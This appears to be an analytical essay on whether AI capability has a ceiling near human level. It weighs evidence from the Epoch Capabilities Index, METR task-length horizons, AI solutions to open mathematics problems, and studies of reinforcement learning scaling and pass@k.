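The Epoch Capabilities Index sums up a model's results on many tests in one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and uses it to combine results from about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. The method applies the S-shaped curve of item response theory to whole tests instead of single questions. A model's expected score depends on a(C − D), where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability.

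Suppose a is 1 for both an easy test and a hard one, and a model scores 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. On that curve, the model is 2 steps above the easy test's difficulty and 2 steps below the hard test's, so the hard test is 4 steps harder. A later model that scores 88% on the hard test is 4 steps more capable than the first model. The easy test could hardly have measured that difference, because the later model would score 99.8% on it, and any better model would score about the same.

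No model has to take every test, but the distance between neighbouring tests is unknown unless some models take both and score in the middle range on each. The scale therefore has no top, but it extends only as far as people can write and mark harder tests. The scale is already less precise at its upper end. In Epoch AI's 2026 data, the 90% interval is 2.8 points wide for o1, from December 2024, and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026.

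The numbers are a convention. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI's abilities, explains that Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places all other models relative to them. On the scale that Ho and colleagues first used, the best models gained about 0.6 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which is 12 points on the current scale.

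Scores also shift as new results come in, so a lead of a point or two means little. Gemini 3 Pro was 2 points ahead of GPT-5.2 in Epoch AI's data from December 2025, but slightly behind it in the data from August 2026.

The ranking has some outside support. *Frontier Lag* compares the index with ratings from Arena, a website where users see two models' answers and vote for the better one. The two measures have a correlation of 0.93, although the index is based on marked tests and Arena's ratings on users' preferences.

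### A faster rise since 2024

| Released | Best model so far | Index |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |

Reasoning models seem to account for the near-doubling of the index's growth rate in April 2024. When Epoch AI separates them from other models, the best reasoning models improve by 14 points a year and the best other models by 6. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both from July 2026, scored within 1.5 points of Claude Fable 5 but did not pass it. That pause is too short, and the margins of error are too wide, to show that the index has plateaued. Anthropic's internal version of the index rose about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, according to a METR investigation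 that Cotra (2026) discusses in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

No person has a score on the index, so it has no human baseline. FrontierMath gives a rough idea of where one might be, but only for mathematics. At the end of 2025, the best model's FrontierMath score was in the middle of Epoch AI's estimated human range. The index had risen 12.4 points over the previous year, and it rose another 7.4 in the next six months. The index shows no slowdown as models passed through the human range in mathematics.

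These gains are plotted by date, and both compute and methods improved over that period. Ho and colleagues estimate that each year developers need about one-sixth as much training compute to reach the same capability. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, then a gain of 14 points a year is also a gain of 14 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. A steady gain for each tenfold increase is the pattern expected from diminishing returns without a ceiling.

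Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked whether the speed-up also appears in other measures. It fitted eight formulas to the index, to METR's measure of task length, to a combination of mathematics tests and to WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems, and compared how well each formula predicted later results. Progress had sped up on the first three measures, and two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, described it best. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep.

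Only two of the eight formulas could describe a slowdown, so this was mainly a test for acceleration. But the winning formula was one of those two, and its fitted line was steeper for the newer models even though the formula also allowed a flatter one.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools, and developers have not trained models much for these conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly test programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers.

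### Task length in human time

METR uses a unit that is easier to picture. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that it should complete half the time, where length means how long a human expert takes. METR finds it in three steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed.
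2. The model attempts each task six times, with tools and a limit on how much it may write.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^s),

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and s is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and s = 1, a model would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

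The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work by itself. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never completed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

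In March 2025 METR found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-5's result came that August, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours by November, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By March, Cotra already thought that prediction was too low.

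Scored the same way as the models, the professionals who supplied the human times have a horizon of only about an hour and a half. This probably understates their ability, because they were new to the tasks and METR asked them to work as fast as they could. Taken at face value, this figure means models passed human level on this measure in 2025. Six months after GPT-5, the longest horizon was about five times as long, so growth did not slow at that point.

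METR does not fit a curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated asymptote. Researchers face the same difficulty when they estimate the floor of a loss curve from models whose loss is still far above it.

The old tasks could not measure this growth for long. METR warned in May 2026 that estimates of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update on METR's tests of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new task set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially. It gives the doubling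 time in METR's earlier plot as four months, down from the original seven.

### Fewer people to compare with

Timing people on long tasks is expensive. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the human times for the other 26.

The newest horizons are very uncertain because there are so few long tasks. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A doubling time calculated from only GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from a little over one month to five months. METR's trend is steadier because it uses many models.

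*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to measure the effect of errors in the human completion times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number doesn't change how long they take to double.

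An error that increases with task length would be more serious. Suppose the longest horizon appears to rise from 1 hour to 16 (four doublings), but METR's estimate for the longest tasks is twice the true human time. The real rise would be from 1 hour to 8 (three doublings), and the true doubling time would be a third longer. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, which is one likely cause of such an error.

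Even a large error of this kind would only exaggerate real growth. Bad estimates could hide a plateau only if the estimated human times kept inflating as fast as the horizons rose.

### What counts as an equal step

How large an advance appears depends on the scale, and the data give no basis for treating one scale as the true measure. Claude Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks after Claude Opus 4.5, raised the longest task horizon by seven hours, which is more than all previous AI progress combined on that measure. The same increase was about one and a quarter doublings. On Epoch AI's index, the advance was 5 points, a fifth of the gain since Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

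Human time isn't an even measure of difficulty for models either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without the usual assumption that each multiple of human time is equally hard. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A steadily improving model would seem to improve quickly over the first range and then slow down. Outside that first range, the usual assumption works fairly well, so this unevenness can't explain the rise from two hours to 12.

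The acceleration in Epoch AI's index is open to a similar doubt. Many tests added since 2024 involve mathematics, code and multi-step reasoning, the skills that reasoning models are trained for. If the newer tests separate these models more sharply, the index could turn upwards where the old and new tests join, even if the underlying pace of progress hadn't changed. The constant a in the formula corrects for sharper tests, but only if scores on every test follow an S-curve of the same shape. METR also joins a set of short tasks to a set of longer ones, so the index and the time horizon may both have sped up in 2024 partly because of how their tests were joined.

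Rescaling could hide a ceiling. The index's formula stretches the differences between scores near 100%, so a score that approached 100% without reaching it could appear as a steady rise in capability. A straight line on the index is therefore weak evidence against a ceiling by itself.

The results showing that models overtook specialists on GPQA and FrontierMath are safer evidence, because they would hold under any rescaling that keeps scores in the same order. How quickly the models overtook them remains uncertain.

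### Problems that no person had solved

An unsolved problem needs no human baseline, since every mathematician who has tried it has failed. Within about a week at the end of 2026, AI systems settled three famous open problems and contributed to a proof of a fourth.

The first two problems are about optimization. Linear programming finds the best value of a quantity, such as a factory's profit, subject to limits written as linear inequalities. The possible solutions form a shape with flat sides, often in thousands of dimensions, and a best solution can be found at one of its corners. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that a fairly short path along the edges joins any two corners of such a shape. On November 24 OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof, along with a method for linear programming whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. Sophie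 Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), calls the conjecture and the search for such a method the two big open problems in optimization. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Gil Kalai, 2026) also reports the disproof, which passed the proof checker Lean.

The two results are consistent. The simplex method, the best-known method for linear programming, walks along the edges of a shape from corner to corner. If some shapes have only long paths between certain corners, no version of the simplex method can always be fast, so a method that is always fast has to work differently. OpenAI's system produced such a method as well as a counterexample, so its success was not limited to disproving other people's conjectures.

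The invariant subspace problem is about operators, rules that transform the points of a space while preserving sums and multiples. In a space with a finite number of complex dimensions, at least two, every operator maps some smaller subspace into itself. For decades nobody knew whether the same was true in infinite-dimensional Hilbert spaces for operators that stretch no vector by more than a fixed factor. On December 2 Anthropic posted a five-page paper with a counterexample. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the argument and that a formal version passed computer checks. The paper is too short for its length to explain why mathematicians hadn't found the argument.

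The Riemann hypothesis, proved with AI in November, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it concerns the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. This proof is the hardest result to explain away, because AI's success can't be attributed to a lack of earlier work by able people.

These results show that AI systems can do more than reproduce mathematics that people already know. They are weaker evidence that AI has surpassed the best mathematicians, because good mathematicians also solve problems that no one before them could solve. But it would be extraordinary for any one person to solve several problems of this standing in such a short time.

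The results also do not refute every argument for a ceiling. A system limited by Genewein and colleagues' abstraction barrier could still combine known ideas in ways nobody had tried, and mathematicians would have to study the proofs to judge whether any of them depends on a new concept.

The results are also separate points rather than a curve, because each problem can be solved for the first time only once and nobody can say how much harder one problem is than another. The successes are public, but not the number of problems that the same systems tried and failed to solve. To get a curve, mathematicians could agree on a long list of open problems, estimate the difficulty of each in advance, and give every new model the same amount of computation to work on all of them. The share solved at each level of difficulty would then show whether progress was continuing, even without a human score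 for comparison.

### Work that a computer can't check

A computer can often check whether a proof is correct. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that can be checked this way and on open-ended ones, though they expect its abilities to keep improving quickly overall. If they are right about the gap, AI could plateau near human level in some kinds of work but not in others, and an index built mostly from checkable tests would miss the plateau.

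METR's November update supports part of this. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had earlier found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their results fall substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of checking it automatically.

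A low score doesn't show that progress has stopped, however. When METR estimated time horizons in other fields, it found very different lengths but similar exponential growth. Suppose the horizon in one field is one-sixteenth as long as in programming, and both double every four months. The first field then stays four doublings, or 16 months, behind. If its horizon doubled once a year instead, it would grow fourfold in two years while the horizon in programming grew 64-fold. The gap would widen, as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe, but the slower field would still be improving. To show a plateau, researchers would have to give successive models the same open-ended tasks and find that the results had stopped rising.

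Researchers would also need a way to recognise work better than their own. If people mark an essay by how closely it agrees with expert opinion, a model with better judgement than the experts loses marks wherever it disagrees with them, so the marking would make its score level off near human level. For some open-ended work, researchers can avoid this problem by waiting for results. They could, for example, fund research directions chosen by models and others chosen by experienced scientists, then count the useful discoveries from each several years later. By then, the models being tested would be long out of date.

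## Reinforcement learning curves with a fitted ceiling

The best direct evidence for a ceiling comes from reinforcement learning on language models in which a program checks the answers. In the largest public study of how this training scales, success rates levelled off well below 100%.

### An S-shaped curve

For that study, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour). Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted 1,000 held-back problems 16 times each. The share of correct attempts, called the pass rate, followed

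R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

C is the compute in GPU-hours, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the asymptote. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises around that point.

Two published fits show how these constants together shape the curve. The standard run allowed up to about 14,000 tokens per answer and had A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542. A run that allowed up to 32,000 tokens per answer had A = 0.645, B = 1.89 and C_mid = 11,272. Suppose both start from a pass rate of 0.35.

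| GPU-hours | 2,542 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard answers | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Long answers | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

At 8,000 GPU-hours, the standard run has made 90% of its total gain and the long-answer run only 34%. Anyone who compared the runs at that point would choose the standard method, which has the lower ceiling. Increasing the standard run's compute sixfold from 16,000 GPU-hours adds less than one percentage point.

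Khatri and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to the early part of a run and then training for longer. Fits to the first 8,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 16,000. In the longest run, a fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours gave an asymptote of 0.645 and closely matched the results up to 100,000. Three repeats of one run gave asymptotes that agreed to within about 0.02.

These tests mostly doubled the compute, and by then the curve was already nearly flat. With the same assumed start, the longest run's fit predicts a rise of about 1.4 points between 50,000 and 100,000 hours. A straight line on a logarithmic axis, with the fit's slope at 50,000 hours, would predict a rise of 2.3 points. The two predictions differ by less than a point, although only the fitted curve has a ceiling.

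The fitted asymptote also depends on the formula, as the floor of a loss curve does. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the same run, the asymptote was 1.0 with data from 1,500 to 50,000 hours, and 0.74 when they left out everything before 5,000 hours. The S-shaped formula gave 0.645 both times. They reject the value of 1.0 because the run was visibly levelling off near 0.65. The S-curve clearly describes this run better, but that doesn't establish what would happen after ten times as much training.

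### What sets the asymptote

Changes to the training method moved the fitted ceiling a long way, even though the held-back problems came from the same collection.

| Change | Fitted asymptote before | After |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Longer answers | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| 2,048 answers per training step instead of 768 | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| A larger model, Llama-4 Scout | 0.610 | 0.710 |

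The loss function, the formula that turns rewards into changes to the model, also made a large difference. Other choices mainly changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling. These included how to average the loss over answers, how to rescale the rewards, and whether the processors that generate answers wait for those that update the model.

This division isn't fixed. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into one method, ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time. The asymptotes all agreed within the margin of error, even when the reversed choice was the arithmetic precision or the loss function, which had mattered so much before. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026), a survey, lists precision among the factors that mostly affect speed. Rounding errors had probably made the earlier, less stable method stall. If so, its asymptote of 0.52 was the point where that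 method stopped working well, and had little to do with how hard the problems were.

Human ability can't explain the differences in the table, because it was the same in every row. Nobody gave the 1,000 problems to people under the same conditions, so there is no human score to compare with the fitted ceilings. Errors in the answer key could keep every run below 1, but they can't explain why a larger model gets closer to 1.

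The model's abilities before reinforcement learning also matter. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to a billion parameters on human chess games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then rewarded them for solving chess puzzles. After the same amount of reinforcement learning, models with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles, with a rank correlation of 0.93 at the smallest amount of compute and 0.99 at the largest. For the one model size with long enough runs to fit an S-curve, the asymptote was also higher when the pretraining loss was lower. A billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern in its scores, though Shen and colleagues did not fit asymptotes for it.

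This is a small version of the experiment that would test Pachocki's view of loss, and the result supports that view. It also suggests how the ceiling argument could still apply to models trained with reinforcement learning. If pretraining on human text determines how much reinforcement learning can improve a model, the limit on learning from people might remain.

The usual training method could produce such a limit. The model writes a group of answers to each problem and learns from the difference between each answer's reward and the group's average. If all the answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a 15% chance of at least one success in a group of 16. For a model that solves it once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is about 0.2%. The model therefore learns almost nothing from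 problems far beyond its starting ability until progress on easier ones raises its chance of solving them.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

A pass rate of 0.61 could mean that a model always solves 61% of the problems and never solves the rest, or that it solves every problem 61% of the time. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, separated these cases by giving models many attempts. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k is

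1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems, the trained model should stay ahead of the base model it started from, however many attempts both get. If training only makes existing abilities more reliable, the base model should catch up with enough attempts.

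It caught up and usually pulled ahead. The figures below are for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 821 competition problems it did not train on.

| Training steps | Solved on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Programming and visual problems gave similar results. On a 30-problem mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those and no others. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base model's higher count. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of them. The base model also gave high probability to the solutions that the trained model wrote.

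The evidence that training adds no abilities is stronger than the evidence that it removes them. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, and models trained with three of them slightly exceeded the base model's 69.1% at 256 attempts. The larger drop came with longer training on only 2,000 problems, which the model went through about 29 times. With one attempt, the model scored 42.5% on those problems but only 28.3% on new ones, so overfitting may account for some of the loss.

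Yue and colleagues contrast this with Go, where self-play took programs far beyond their starting point. They suggest that a language model needs its pretraining to find any correct answers, because there are too many possible texts to explore from scratch, but that it then rarely tries anything its pretraining makes unlikely. Training a model of the same size on solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, raised its score at every number of attempts, so the network itself was not the limit.

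### The replies

Some later studies support Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The study found that longer training also improved reasoning modestly.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, argue that the result doesn't carry over to models that use tools. They trained a model to search a set of documents, then gave it and its base model 64 attempts at each problem. On 100 questions that required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality, the trained model solved five that the base model never did and failed one that the base model solved. On 100 questions that needed two independent searches, it also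 gained five and lost one. On 100 mathematics problems without tools, which were not part of the training, it gained three and lost three.

These numbers are small enough that, if training had made no difference, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur by chance about one time in five. Across both sets of search questions, ten were gained and two lost, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in 26. The results suggest that training added something, but 64 attempts are too few to distinguish a problem the base model never solves from one it solves once in 200 attempts.

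The chess experiments have a similar difficulty. On hard puzzles, Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three choices. They describe such moves as nearly absent before training, but a move with a probability of 4% would turn up at least once in 64 attempts 93% of the time, so many of these moves would count as existing abilities on the repeated-attempts test. Training also reinforced wrong moves on hard puzzles, which helps explain why the larger models solved more puzzles in one attempt but hardly any more in 16 attempts.

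Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both outcomes with the same trained model. The model did worse than its base model on some mathematics tests with 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, training raised the score from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Across 240 questions, the trained model used fewer strategies per question than the base model, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. Sixteen attempts is a small sample, since a strategy the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from it 44% of the time.

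Cheng and colleagues prove that a model can start or stop solving problems within a given number of attempts just by changing how often it uses strategies it already has. For example, a base model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts. If training raises the success rate to one in 100, the model will almost certainly solve it within 1,024, though it has only become better at something it could already do.

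Whether this is a new ability or a more reliable one is then largely a matter of definition. A program that typed at random would eventually write any proof, so "can solve it at least once" means little without a limit on attempts. For someone who needs the answer, going from one success in a million attempts to one in two is as useful as gaining a new ability, particularly when nothing can pick out the correct answer from the rest.

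The dispute also has less to do with a human-level ceiling than it seems. Yue and colleagues' limit is what the base model can do in hundreds of attempts, and they did not compare that with what people can do. A base model could have a small chance of producing a proof that no mathematician has found. Reinforcement learning could then take a system past the best human result just by making such proofs more likely.

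### The cost of further gains

Rising compute requirements could stop progress even without an asymptote. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to compare the gains from more reinforcement learning with the gains from more computation per answer. Matching the gain from 100 times as much compute per answer typically takes 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning, so the reinforcement learning curve is half as steep when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis.

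Ord argues that such increases were possible only because developers started from a very low level. Khatri and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model that used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. A 27-fold increase would match the pretraining compute, and a 10,000-fold increase would take 375 times as much. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), an essay on the same argument, Ord adds that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from teaching models to make use of longer reasoning, which increases the compute needed for every answer.

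Epoch AI's *how persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that more computation at answering time is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already do. But it says the data on reinforcement learning are limited and that methods have probably become much more efficient since the models Ord studied. It also argues that reinforcement learning makes some tasks possible that no amount of computation at answering time would, which Yue and colleagues dispute. The cost of reaching a given level of ability has also fallen quickly.

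Ord's estimate describes steady diminishing returns, with no change at human level, so any stopping point would depend on budgets.

### Whether fitted ceilings held

A fitted ceiling is a prediction about later training, and studies in 2026 tested several. Cheng and colleagues fitted both the S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic axis to the first 200 steps of training, then continued to step 350, nearly double the compute. Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, the scores of a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, which has no ceiling. When a model was trained on both mathematics and programming, its scores flattened, and the S-curve described their average better. Shen and colleagues used straight lines for most of their runs because they thought the ceiling could not be identified until a run had nearly reached it.

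Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, ran a broader check on about 7,000 versions of language models. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models fall below after all later training, and fitted an S-curve to these scores. They then tested whether the curve from one period of a few months still held in the next.

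On four of six tests, including GPQA and a harder version of MMLU, the share of newer models below the old boundary stayed within two percentage points of 98%. The main exception was a set of hard mathematics problems, on which newer models kept exceeding the old boundary. Zhang, Jin and colleagues then evaluated another 2,400 open models released up to March 2026, and the boundaries again held for most tests. Mathematics was still the main exception, and nearly all of the improvement was among models with the most pretraining compute.

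For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary rose from 3% to 94% on the mathematics problems between the earliest and latest models in the data, but only from 15% to 52% on the harder MMLU. Developers have also trained models of this size on more text, so better training methods explain only part of the rise. But the old ceilings failed soonest in mathematics, where developers can most easily use reinforcement learning with automatic checking.

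The S-shape is weak evidence that scores stop rising, because Zhang, Jin and colleagues chose formulas that must level off at or below 100%. A stable boundary describes what a given amount of compute achieves, and more compute can still take a model past it. At 10²⁴ operations, the GPQA boundary was 42%, well below the scores of specialists and the best models of 2026.
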